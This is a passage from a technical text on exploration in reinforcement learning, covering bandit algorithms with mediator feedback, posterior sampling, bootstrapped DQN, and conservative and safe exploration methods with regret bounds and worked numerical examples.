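An agent that splits its episodes equally among approved policies keeps running the worse ones as often as the better ones, even after it has enough data to tell them apart. To keep its regret low, it should run the better policies more often while still checking that it hasn't misjudged the others.

The simplest way to do this is to treat each policy as an arm of a bandit. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, computes for each policy

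average return + √(α log t / Tₜ)

and runs the policy with the highest total. Here t is the current episode, Tₜ is the number of episodes the policy has run so far, and α sets the amount of exploration. The second term shrinks when a policy runs and slowly grows when it does not, so every policy eventually gets another chance.

This leads to high regret when there are many policies. With returns between 0 and 1 and N unrelated arms, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over T episodes is of the order √(NT), according to Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*. For 100 policies and 10,000 episodes, √(NT) is 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. But the four-by-four grid has 4¹⁵ deterministic policies, over a billion, because the agent has four moves on each of fifteen squares. UCB1 would need over a billion episodes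 just to try each policy once.

### Evidence about policies that did not run

UCB1 uses only the return of each episode and ignores the trajectory. But if two policies could both have produced a trajectory, its return is evidence about both. In *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback*, Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2021) call the observed trajectory mediator feedback because it comes between the choice of policy and the return.

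To use it, they estimate the performance of every policy θ from all t − 1 past episodes with the balanced estimator, also known as the balance heuristic:

Ĵₜ(θ) = (1/(t − 1)) Σᵢ [ p_θ(τᵢ) / Φₜ(τᵢ) ] R(τᵢ)

Here p_θ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under policy θ, and Φₜ(τ) is its average probability under the policies that ran in those episodes.

The noise in the estimate depends on how much θ differs from the policies that ran. Metelli and colleagues measure this difference by

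d₂ = Σ_τ p_θ(τ)² / Φₜ(τ)

which is 1 if θ behaves exactly like the mixture of past policies and grows as they diverge. The variance of the estimate is at most d₂/(t − 1), whereas T episodes of θ itself would give a limit of 1/T. The past data are therefore worth about

ηₜ(θ) = (t − 1) / d₂

episodes of θ, which Metelli and colleagues call the effective number of trajectories.

Suppose the agent has run 100 episodes with a policy that chooses between two moves by a fair coin toss at each step, and θ makes the first move 60% of the time. Each step multiplies d₂ by (0.6² + 0.4²)/0.5 = 1.04. If episodes last ten steps, d₂ is 1.48 and the data count as 68 episodes of θ, but if they last a hundred steps, d₂ is about 50 and the data count as only two. The effective number is never lower than the number of times θ has run, so by this measure the agent loses nothing by including the other policies'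 data.

A few very large weights can still dominate the estimate. Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, therefore truncate the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap itself. In the 2021 version the cap is

Mₜ(θ) = √( t d₂ / (α log t) ).

Truncation makes the estimate too low, by at most d₂/Mₜ. With d₂ = 2 and α = 2, the cap Mₜ is about 12 after 1,000 episodes and 269 after a million, so the largest possible error falls from 0.17 to 0.007. The cap can rise because a single large weight changes the average less when the agent averages over more episodes.

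### Following the leader, OPTIMIST and RANDOMIST

Metelli and colleagues analyse three algorithms that use these estimates. In each episode, all three go through the same steps:

1. Compute the truncated estimate for every policy from all past trajectories.
2. Add an adjustment to each estimate.
3. Run the policy with the highest total for one episode.
4. Add the new trajectory to the data.

They differ only in the adjustment. Follow-the-leader adds nothing and runs the policy that currently looks best. OPTIMIST, which Papini and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds

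(1 + √2) √( α log t / ηₜ(θ) ).

This resembles UCB1's bonus, but it shrinks whenever the agent collects relevant data, even if θ itself does not run.

RANDOMIST adds a random number instead. For each policy, it draws a × ηₜ random zeros and ones with equal probability, divides their sum by ηₜ, and adds a constant b to make up for the truncation. If b is the same for all policies, this raises every policy's estimate by a/2 + b on average, so the exploration comes from the spread, which is larger for policies with less data.

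Suppose that after 1,000 episodes one policy has an effective number of 500 and another has 20. With α = 2, OPTIMIST adds 0.40 to the first and 2.01 to the second. With a = 8.1, RANDOMIST adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.06 to the first and 0.32 to the second, so the less familiar policy sometimes scores highest by chance.

In an ordinary bandit, follow-the-leader can get stuck. If a good policy has an unlucky first episode, the agent may never run it again and so never learn that it is good. With mediator feedback, the estimate for that policy can keep improving while the agent runs others. This works if d₂ is finite for every pair of policies, in both directions, a condition Metelli and colleagues call perfect mediator feedback. If v is the largest of these values, t − 1 episodes are worth at least (t − 1)/v episodes of each policy, whichever policies the agent ran.

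### Constant and logarithmic regret

Metelli and colleagues prove two lower bounds for a choice between two policies whose performance differs by Δ. In the first, each policy's trajectories are informative about the other, in the sense that the KL divergence between their trajectory distributions is finite in both directions. There are tasks of this kind on which every algorithm has a regret of at least

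1 / (32Δ)

once the number of episodes is large enough. In the second, the divergence is infinite in at least one direction, and there are tasks on which every algorithm has a regret after n episodes of at least

log(Δ²n) / (8Δ).

For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, the bounds are about 0.3 and 5.8. After a million episodes, the first is still 0.3, but the second has risen to 11.5. The second keeps growing because running one policy teaches the agent nothing about the other, so it has to return to the worse one now and then, which adds 0.1 to the regret each time.

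The upper bounds have the same two forms.

| Algorithm | Regret if v is finite | Regret if v is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Follow-the-leader | constant | can be linear |
| OPTIMIST | constant | logarithmic |
| RANDOMIST | constant | logarithmic, if a is above 8 |

The constants, however, are very large. For each suboptimal policy, the leading terms of OPTIMIST's two bounds are

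(48αv/Δ) × log(24αv/Δ²) and (24α/Δ) × log n.

With Δ = 0.1, v = 2 and α = 2, the first bound is a constant of about 17,600 and the second is 480 log n, so the constant bound is smaller only after roughly 10¹⁶ episodes. At 10,000 episodes the logarithmic bound is about 4,400, but an agent that always ran the worse of two policies would have a regret of only 1,000. The logarithmic bound is lower than that agent's regret only after about 52,000 episodes.

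RANDOMIST's logarithmic bound is far looser because it contains the factor exp(16/(a − 8)), which is e¹⁶⁰ for a = 8.1. Even with the best value of a, about 26, the leading term is about 6.8 million times log n. These theorems establish how regret grows in the long run, but are little help in predicting how large it will be in practice.

### Experiments with mediator feedback

Metelli and colleagues first tested the algorithms on a problem with five policies, in which each trajectory is a single number. The policies draw this number from normal distributions with means of 0, 1, 2, 2.95 and 3, and the return is a quarter of the number, limited to between 0 and 1. The fifth policy is the best and the fourth is nearly as good. The researchers varied the widths of the distributions to create two settings with a finite v and two with an infinite v. In the finite settings, log v was 2.25 and 900,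 which corresponds to standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 if all five distributions have the same width.

Over 20 runs, follow-the-leader had near-linear regret in one setting where v was infinite and in the one where log v was 900. Although e⁹⁰⁰ is finite, policies with a v that large share no information in practice. RANDOMIST with a = 8.1 did better than OPTIMIST in all but one setting, where OPTIMIST's regret stayed constant. When the policies shared little information, UCB1 did better than OPTIMIST. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average return for each policy and runs the one with the highest draw, also did very well, even though it did not use the trajectories. Metelli and colleagues attribute this to its correct assumption about the distribution of returns.

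In the second experiment, a linear-quadratic control problem, the agent's action was a gain θ times the state. The agent chose among 100 hyperpolicies, each of which draws θ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a centre between −1 and 1. Because the randomness is in θ, d₂ does not grow with the length of the episode. For two centres a distance x apart, d₂ is exp(x²/0.15²), which is about 1.02 for neighbours and 10⁷⁷ for the two extremes. By running one hyperpolicy, the agent therefore learns a lot about nearby ones and almost nothing about distant ones.

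Both OPTIMIST and RANDOMIST had lower regret than UCB1 in this problem. They did about equally well with a = 8.1, and RANDOMIST improved significantly with a = 1.1, which is too low for the logarithmic guarantee to hold. GP-UCB, which assumes that similar parameters give similar returns, also did well, but its guarantee depends on choosing the right measure of similarity.

On Mountain Car the agent could choose from a continuous range of hyperpolicies, so it could not compare them all. OPTIMIST searches a grid over the range that becomes finer over time, and its computing time in episode t grows as t^(1 + d/2) for d parameters, or t⁶ for ten parameters. RANDOMIST draws a hyperpolicy approximately according to its chance of having the highest total reward, which takes time proportional to dt² with careful programming. In five runs it learned faster and ended with better policies than OPTIMIST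 and two policy-gradient methods, one of them PGPE. The proofs for RANDOMIST cover only finite sets of policies, so this version is a heuristic.

### Many similar policies

OPTIMIST's bounds add a term for every suboptimal policy, so they still grow with the number of policies. Eldowa and colleagues avoid most of this growth with a measure called the capacity, C. It is based on how far the policies' trajectory distributions are from their mixture, using the mixing proportions that make this distance largest. C is 0 if all the policies behave identically and at most N − 1 for N policies.

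Their bound is for EXP4, an older algorithm that gives each policy a weight and lowers the weight exponentially as the policy's estimated losses add up. It then picks policies at random in proportion to their weights. Over T episodes its regret is at most

2 √(e C T log N)

unless T is very small. The number of policies enters directly only through its logarithm, which is about 21 for a billion policies. The bound holds even if the return for a given trajectory changes from one episode to the next.

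In one of their examples, each of N policies favours one of N outcomes. It picks that outcome with probability ε and otherwise picks any of the N at random, so C = ε²(N − 1). For 100 policies and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 7,000 if ε is 1 and 700 if ε is 0.1. This benefit depends on seeing the outcome of each episode. Eldowa and colleagues also prove that if the learner saw only the average loss of the policy it chose, its regret could be of the order √(NT) however similar the policies were. EXP4 also still has to store and update a weight for each of the billion policies, which is a practical obstacle.

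These results favour similar policies, whereas diverse exploration looks for different ones because it has a different aim. Regret here measures the loss against the best policy in a fixed set, so an agent choosing among a hundred near-copies loses little whichever it picks, because the best is hardly better than the rest. Diverse exploration uses its data to find policies outside the current set, and near-copies would contribute little to that.

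### Posterior sampling

Comparing whole trajectories wastes some information. On the grid, two deterministic policies that follow different routes never produce each other's trajectories, so the balanced estimator treats them as unrelated even if their routes share most of their steps. An agent that learns how each move works can reuse what it learned on the shared steps.

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, does this without listing the policies at all. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first regret bound for it. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the Markov decision processes it might be facing, and then repeats four steps:

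1. Update the distribution with all the data so far, which gives the posterior.
2. Draw one complete Markov decision process from the posterior.
3. Compute the optimal policy for that process.
4. Follow this policy for a whole episode and record what happens.

Suppose a move has succeeded in two of four tries and the agent initially considered all success rates equally likely. The rates it draws then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so in some episodes it plans as if the move nearly always works. After 200 successes in 400 tries, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the rates drawn for this move change the agent's plans little from one episode to the next. Throughout, the agent runs each policy with the probability that this policy is optimal, given the data.

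The proof rests on the fact that, given the data, the true process and the sampled one have the same distribution. The best possible return in the sampled process is therefore equal on average to the best possible return in the true one. The expected regret of an episode is then

E[ return of πₜ in the sampled process − return of πₜ in the true process ]

where πₜ is the policy that the agent runs. The unknown best policy has dropped out. If the agent loses much return on average, its policy must be doing worse than the sampled process predicted, and the data from the episode help to correct the prediction.

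For S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, Osband and colleagues bound the expected regret by a constant times

τ S √( A T log(SAT) ).

The number of policies does not appear. For the grid, the bound depends on 16 states and 4 actions instead of a billion policies.

PSRL's regret bound is again loose. One test comparing PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar bound, used RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left always works and earns a small reward at the end, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward. With 20-step episodes and 10,000 steps, PSRL's measured regret was 69, while the constants in the proof give a bound of about 318,000. That bound is higher than the largest possible regret, which is 10,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the proof assumes.

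| Task, 10,000 steps | PSRL's regret | UCRL2's regret |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random tasks, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random tasks, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The experimenters drew the random tasks from PSRL's prior, which gave PSRL an advantage. RiverSwim is the fairer test because the prior did not match it.

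The theorem bounds Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over tasks drawn from the prior. If the regret is 10 on 99% of tasks and 10,000 on the other 1%, the average is about 110. A low bound therefore doesn't rule out bad results on particular tasks, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also points out. The average regret on any group of tasks is at most the bound divided by the group's prior probability, so the guarantee is meaningful for groups with a reasonable prior probability.

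### Posterior sampling and optimism

An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 works out which processes are plausible given the data and plans for the one that allows the highest return. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) prove that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm whose bound is proved in the usual way.

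PSRL often does much better than UCRL2 because UCRL2 is too optimistic. UCRL2 sets separate limits for each state and action, then assumes the most favourable value everywhere at once. If a return depends on 100 independent estimates, each off by about 1, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 10. Assuming the best case for every estimate makes the total about 100 too high. PSRL instead draws randomly from the posterior, which makes some estimates too high and others too low, so the error in the total is a realistic size.

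UCBVI is an optimistic algorithm that adds its bonuses while working backwards through the episode, and it has the best possible worst-case rate. Shortly before it was published, Osband and Van Roy suspected that any optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would take too much computation, which now looks too pessimistic. Their theorem does not cover UCBVI because the algorithm's optimistic values need not all come from a single plausible process.

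For plain PSRL, a matching result came only in September 2026. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that over K episodes of H steps its Bayesian regret grows as

√(S A H³ K)

up to logarithmic factors, whatever the prior. No algorithm can do better on every prior when the rules may change from step to step within an episode. Earlier bounds either grew faster or assumed, for example, that learning about one state reveals nothing about another.

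The difficulty was that the agent computes its values from the same draw that supplies its transition probabilities, so errors in the two are linked. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true process with the observed transition frequencies, which confines the linked errors to a single term. They show that this term is small in the long run.

The bound also contains a term of order S²AH², which grows with K only through logarithms. With the grid's 16 states and 4 actions and episodes of six steps, the growing term overtakes this one only after about 98,000 episodes, even ignoring logarithms. On tasks like the grid, where the rules are the same at every step, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of √H, so the question is still open for those tasks.

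Other work extends posterior sampling beyond small sets of states or strengthens its guarantees. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that regret per episode tends to zero in continuous control tasks, even when the state can grow without limit. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies posterior sampling to Q-learning, which learns values without a model. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) modifies posterior sampling to match the worst-case guarantees of optimism in much more general settings, but no one knows how much computation the sampling step would take.

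### Bootstrapped value functions

PSRL needs an exact posterior and must solve a whole decision process before each episode, which is impractical for something like a video game. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) approximates PSRL by drawing a value function directly. Its network has a shared lower part and ten separate outputs, called heads, that each estimate the value of every action. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends.

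The aim is deep exploration, which means planning several steps ahead to learn something. An agent may have to pass through states that offer neither a reward nor new information to reach one that does. If it switched network heads on the way, it could easily turn back, like the agent that tosses a coin on each of the ten squares.

They tested this on chains of N states, where the agent has to keep moving right to earn the full reward of 10. They state that exploration without such planning needs at least 99 + 2^(N − 11) episodes on average to learn this, which is over a million for a chain of 31 states. Bootstrapped DQN learned long chains within the 2,000 episodes allowed. Three variants with the same network architecture did not: one used epsilon-greedy, one followed the majority vote of the heads, and one picked a new head at every step. The last differs from bootstrapped DQN only in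 how long it keeps a head, so its failure is good evidence that keeping the same head for longer helps.

The agent can explore further along the chain if just one head overestimates the value of an untried move at the edge of the explored part, even if no head favors going right in every state from the start. As that head learns, the high value spreads back to earlier states, and the next time the agent picks this head, it goes to the edge and tries the move.

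On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human performance 30% faster on average than DQN with epsilon-greedy, and took less than 20% more computing time. On Montezuma's Revenge, it found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But it did not learn properly from this success, so better exploration alone was not enough.

In principle, each head should train on its own random part of the data, but the agent did about as well when every head trained on all of it. The Atari experiments used this simpler version, and the heads still learned distinct policies that each scored well. Osband and colleagues suggest that random starting weights and separate learning targets kept the policies distinct, but caution that this may not work in every task.

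*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stays closer to the original method by keeping a learned model of the environment, which the agent can use to plan.

### Diverse exploration and regret

Diverse exploration has no regret bound. Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about the variance of performance estimates, but neither limits how many rounds the agent needs to find a better policy. If no new candidate ever passes the test, the agent keeps losing the same amount in each episode, so its regret grows linearly.

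An agent could use OPTIMIST or RANDOMIST to divide its episodes among the approved policies. Its regret against the best of them would grow slowly, but that policy might still be far from the best possible one. The agent would also run the best approved policy more and more often, and so collect much less of the varied data it needs to find better candidates.

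## Limiting losses and accidents during learning

A policy that occasionally fails badly can pass a test on average return. Suppose the trusted baseline policy always has a return of 0.60. A candidate policy has a return of 0.70 in 99 out of 100 episodes and crashes in the other, for a return of 0. Its average return is 0.693, so it should pass a test that requires at least 0.60. Over 1,000 episodes, its total return is about 93 higher than the baseline's, but it crashes about ten times.

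A designer who considers crashes worse than that can penalise them. If a crash gave a return of −9.3, the candidate would only equal the baseline, and a lower return would make it worse. But 72% of 32-episode samples contain no crash, so a t-test would often miss the penalty. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that maximising expected return does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses.

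"Safe" learning can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Good enough on average.** Every policy that the agent runs has an expected return above a bar. Cohen and colleagues use this requirement, and so do Jagerman and colleagues.
- **Within a budget.** The total return never falls too far behind what the baseline would have earned, but a single policy may be poor.
- **No dangerous states.** The agent never enters certain states, or does so only with a very small probability.

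The candidate that crashes meets the first two requirements but fails the third. An agent that runs a terrible policy once after a hundred baseline episodes can meet the second requirement but fail the first. A robot that never moves may meet only the third.

Each requirement can apply throughout learning or only to the finished policy. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) train a policy to visit states as evenly as possible within a limit on cost. They prove that the final policy exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which is enough if the agent learns in a simulator. An agent that learns on the real system also needs a guarantee for the policies it uses while learning.

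### A budget for poor episodes

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue. They require that after every episode t

J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) t J(π_b)

where π_b is the baseline and α is the share of its return that the company can risk. With α = 0.1 and a baseline performance of 0.60, the agent needs an average of 0.54 per episode. Each baseline episode adds 0.06 to its budget.

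Conservative UCB picks the most promising policy as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. Before running it, the agent checks that the budget would stay at or above zero even if every new policy were only as good as its lower confidence bound. An untried policy has a lower bound of 0, so the agent must assume that a trial would reduce the budget by 0.54. It can first try a new policy in episode 10, after running the baseline nine times.

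The wait is shorter if old data already give a higher lower bound. In the next example, which uses invented bounds, one new policy starts with a lower bound of 0.36, which rises as data come in. The new policy looks more promising than the baseline throughout.

| Episode | Lower bound of new policy | Budget before | Budget if the new policy runs | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.18 | baseline |
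| 2 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.12 | baseline |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.06 | baseline |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | new policy |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | −0.06 | baseline |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.00 | new policy |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.06 | new policy |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 | new policy |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.09 | new policy |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.06 | new policy |

The budget jumps between episodes 6 and 7 because the agent revalues its earlier trials whenever the lower bound changes. Once the bound reaches 0.54, further trials use none of the budget. If the bound had stayed at 0.36, the agent could have run the new policy only once in every four episodes.

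A simpler method would be to run the baseline until the budget covers the worst losses that an ordinary bandit algorithm might cause. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's performance, or about 17 in the example. For Conservative UCB with K new policies and n episodes, the regret is of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically. The first term is the usual regret and the second is the cost of caution. With ten new policies and 10,000 episodes, ignoring L and constants, the terms are about 316 and 167. After a million episodes, the first has grown to about 3,160 and the second is still 167.

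Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, apart from L and constants, so no algorithm can avoid the extra loss in the worst case. This holds even if the agent only has to meet the requirement at the end. But the extra loss is small if the baseline is close to the best policy, because the agent then loses little by running it.

The budget is based on expected returns, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received, which suits fields such as investment, but it assumes the baseline's reward is known and constant.

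A budget can also limit something other than lost return. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes a method that chooses among whole controllers while limiting their average overshoot, the distance by which they miss a target. Without the limit, the overshoot would be about 2 cm, and the most cautious choice gives 0.44 cm. With a limit of 0.5 cm, the average was within 0.05 cm of the limit after 20,000 rounds, but learning was slower than with looser limits.

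### Budgets when actions have lasting effects

Running the baseline always rebuilds the budget in a bandit, but in a task without resets, a poor policy may leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline earns little reward for a while. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore accounts for the agent's state as well as its past rewards. If every episode starts from the same state, this problem disappears and the condition is the same as for bandits.

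The agent uses a learned model to compute an optimistic policy and a lower bound on that policy's return. It runs this policy for the whole episode if the budget allows, and otherwise runs the baseline. Transitions from both kinds of episode improve the model.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of episodes spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically with time. But their bound contains the factor H⁵S²A, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This factor is about 8 million for the four-by-four grid with six-step episodes. In tasks without resets, the bound on the time spent on the baseline grows with the square root of the total time.

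They tested the version without resets on a stock-keeping problem in which the best policy earns a reward of 0.603 per step and the baseline 0.565. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative agent never broke the requirement. The same algorithm without a budget learned faster but broke it in many of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

### A limit on every episode

A budget lets the agent use good returns from earlier episodes to offset a terrible one. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unsuitable for a robot that could damage itself in a single walk. They require the expected return to stay above the threshold in every episode, and give two ways to achieve this.

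The first, EpsMix, draws either the baseline or an optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the lower bound on expected return is 0.60 for the baseline and 0.30 for the optimistic policy, and the required return is 0.54. The agent then runs the optimistic policy with probability 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54. The guarantee holds only on average over the draw. In the 20% of episodes that use the optimistic policy, the expected return may be as low as 0.30.

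The other algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first part of each episode and the optimistic policy for the rest. It switches as early as the lower bound allows, and randomises the action at one step so that the bound exactly meets the requirement. With high probability, every policy it runs therefore meets the requirement.

Both algorithms have the same leading regret term as unrestricted learning, plus a term that grows as Δ/κ². Here Δ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and κ is the gap between the baseline and the minimum performance required. Under a cumulative budget, the corresponding term grows as Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)). With Δ = 0.30 and κ = 0.06, the term is six times as large under the stricter requirement as under the cumulative budget.

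In a small random task with five states, both algorithms stayed above the bar in all ten runs, and EpsMix learned slightly faster.

### Steady improvement

*Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) instead requires that no new policy perform worse than the one before it. If the first policy is good enough, so are all the later ones. The learner enforces the requirement through its choice of step size and batch size (the number of trajectories used for each gradient estimate).

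The reasoning relies on smoothness. Suppose the gradient of the return changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, and the estimated gradient g is off by at most e. Then a step of η times g improves the return by at least

η|g|(|g| − e) − ½Lη²|g|².

The first part is the gain if the slope stayed the same, and the second allows for the slope changing along the way. If e is at least |g|, no step is certain to help. Otherwise the guaranteed gain is largest for

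η = (1 − e/|g|) / L.

The error shrinks with the batch size N, roughly as c/√N for some constant c. Maximising the guaranteed gain per trajectory then gives a simple rule:

N = 4c²/|g|² and η = 1/(2L).

With L = 10, c = 5 and |g| = 1, the learner collects 100 trajectories, sets η = 0.05 and gains at least 0.0125. When |g| has fallen to 0.1, it needs 10,000 trajectories for a guaranteed gain of 0.000125. Caution therefore requires far more trajectories near an optimum. The learner also cannot pass through worse policies to reach better ones.

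Papini and colleagues prove that common types of policy, including Gaussian and softmax, are smooth in this sense, and show how to calculate a bound on L.

Smoothness also limits how much expected return an agent can lose by perturbing its parameters. A perturbation of length ρ lowers the expected return by at most |∇J|ρ + ½Lρ². With |∇J| = 0.1, L = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0175. This bound limits the lost return directly, whereas the perturbation radius of conjugate policies limits only the KL divergence.

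### Moving outward from safe settings

A controller with only a few parameters allows larger changes between trials. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the returns of the settings tried so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next one. In the safe version, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent tries only settings whose returns the model predicts, with high confidence, will be above a set threshold.

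Suppose a controller has a single parameter, its gain, and the return changes by at most 0.8 per unit of gain. A gain of 1.0 is known to have a return of at least 0.70, and the lowest acceptable return is 0.54. The margin of 0.16 allows the gain to change by 0.2, so all gains from 0.8 to 1.2 are safe. The agent tries 1.2 and finds a return of at least 0.74, which extends the safe range to 1.45. It keeps trying safe gains, choosing between those that might be the best and those near the edge that might extend the range.

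The guarantee fails if the return can change faster than the agent assumes. The agent also can't cross a range of settings with unacceptable returns, so if gains between 1.6 and 2.0 give returns below the allowed minimum, it will never find a better setting at 2.5.

In this kind of exploration, the agent tests one parameter setting per episode, so it explores entirely at the policy level. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach has worked in the real world but is limited to a few parameters and typically ignores how one step of a task leads to the next.

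### Handing control to a fallback policy

Wendl and colleagues propose SOOPER, a method that does use the steps within an episode. Each state and action has a cost, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit d. The agent starts with a fallback policy that is safe but not very good, which it might have learned in a simulator or from old data.

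At each step, the agent makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes its preferred action now and then follows the fallback policy. If this forecast plus the cost so far is below d, it takes the preferred action. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's action.

The forecast comes from a learned model and includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 5, the cost so far is 2, and the model predicts a further cost of 1.4. With an uncertainty penalty of 1.8, the total is 5.2, so the fallback policy takes over. If the penalty shrinks to 0.9 after more episodes, the total is 4.3 and the agent can go ahead.

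The agent plans inside its model, where dangerous behavior does no harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there, so it learns to avoid being interrupted when it can do better on its own. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It therefore explores at the level of states, although it follows one learned policy per episode.

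Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that:

- the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits;
- the noise is Gaussian;
- the model's stated uncertainty is reliable;
- the fallback policy meets the limit in every version of the environment that is plausible at the start.

Under the same assumptions, the regret after N episodes is of the order

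Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from about N log N observations. The bound is useful only if Γ grows slowly. If it grew as fast as N^(1/7), the bound would be linear in N.

The experiments replace the exact statistical model with an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof does not strictly cover them. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also did so. The team also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and finished with about twice the fallback policy's reward.

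These results concern average cost. If a crash costs 1, the candidate that crashes once in 100 episodes has an expected cost of 0.01. A limit of 0.005 would rule it out but still permit one crash in 200 episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

### Limits on particular states and actions

Earlier methods do address particular states. In García and Fernández's method, the agent adds small amounts of noise to the actions of a policy that imitates a safe baseline. The agent treats a state as known if it is close enough to one in its memory, and the baseline takes over in all other states. With more noise, the agent finds better behaviour sooner but is more likely to cause damage. García and Fernández tested the method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

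In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) give a much stronger guarantee: with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Keeping the risk small at each step would not be enough, because a one in 10,000 chance per step gives a 63% chance of at least one dangerous action over 10,000 steps.

To avoid accidents while learning, the agent stays within a set of state–action pairs that it cannot leave by chance. Every possible next state must have a safe action, which rules out moves that seem harmless but make a later accident unavoidable. The agent enlarges the set by analogy, like a tightrope walker who practises on a low rope before crossing a high one.

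In some respects, the guarantee requires more prior knowledge than SOOPER does. The agent must start with a safe set, know which actions are immediately dangerous, and have a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. The theory also covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas SOOPER works with continuous ones.

### Exploring over policies with a guard

An agent can combine this kind of guard with policy-level exploration. It picks one of its approved policies for the episode, and a fallback policy takes over whenever a forecast or a set of forbidden states triggers the switch. The safety test should then apply to each policy together with the guard, because the agent runs the two in combination.

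Suppose the guard prevents every crash of the candidate from the first example, and episodes in which the guard steps in have a return of 0.50. If it steps in during 2 of 100 episodes, once unnecessarily, the average return is 0.696, slightly better than without the guard. If it steps in during half the episodes, the average is 0.60, and the candidate is no better than the baseline.

The guard also makes the data less varied. If it takes over from both staircase policies on the second square of the grid's diagonal, they finish along the same route and differ only in their first two steps. Because the guard keeps the agent out of the risky states, the agent learns little about what its policies would have done there.

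To use importance sampling, the agent has to record whether the exploring policy or the fallback policy chose each action. Data from a deterministic fallback policy contain no evidence about a candidate that would act differently. But suppose the agent evaluates the candidate with the same guard, and whether the guard steps in depends only on what has happened so far. Then the candidate and the policy that collected the data have the same action probabilities on the guarded steps. These probabilities cancel in the importance weights, so only the other steps add noise. They don't fully cancel in SOOPER, because its guard also depends on the proposed action and changes as the model improves.

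Policy-gradient methods that vary actions can go wrong if they treat the guard's actions as the agent's own. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, solve this by leaving those steps out of one part of the gradient:

∇J = E[ ( Σₜ mₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) R(τ) ]

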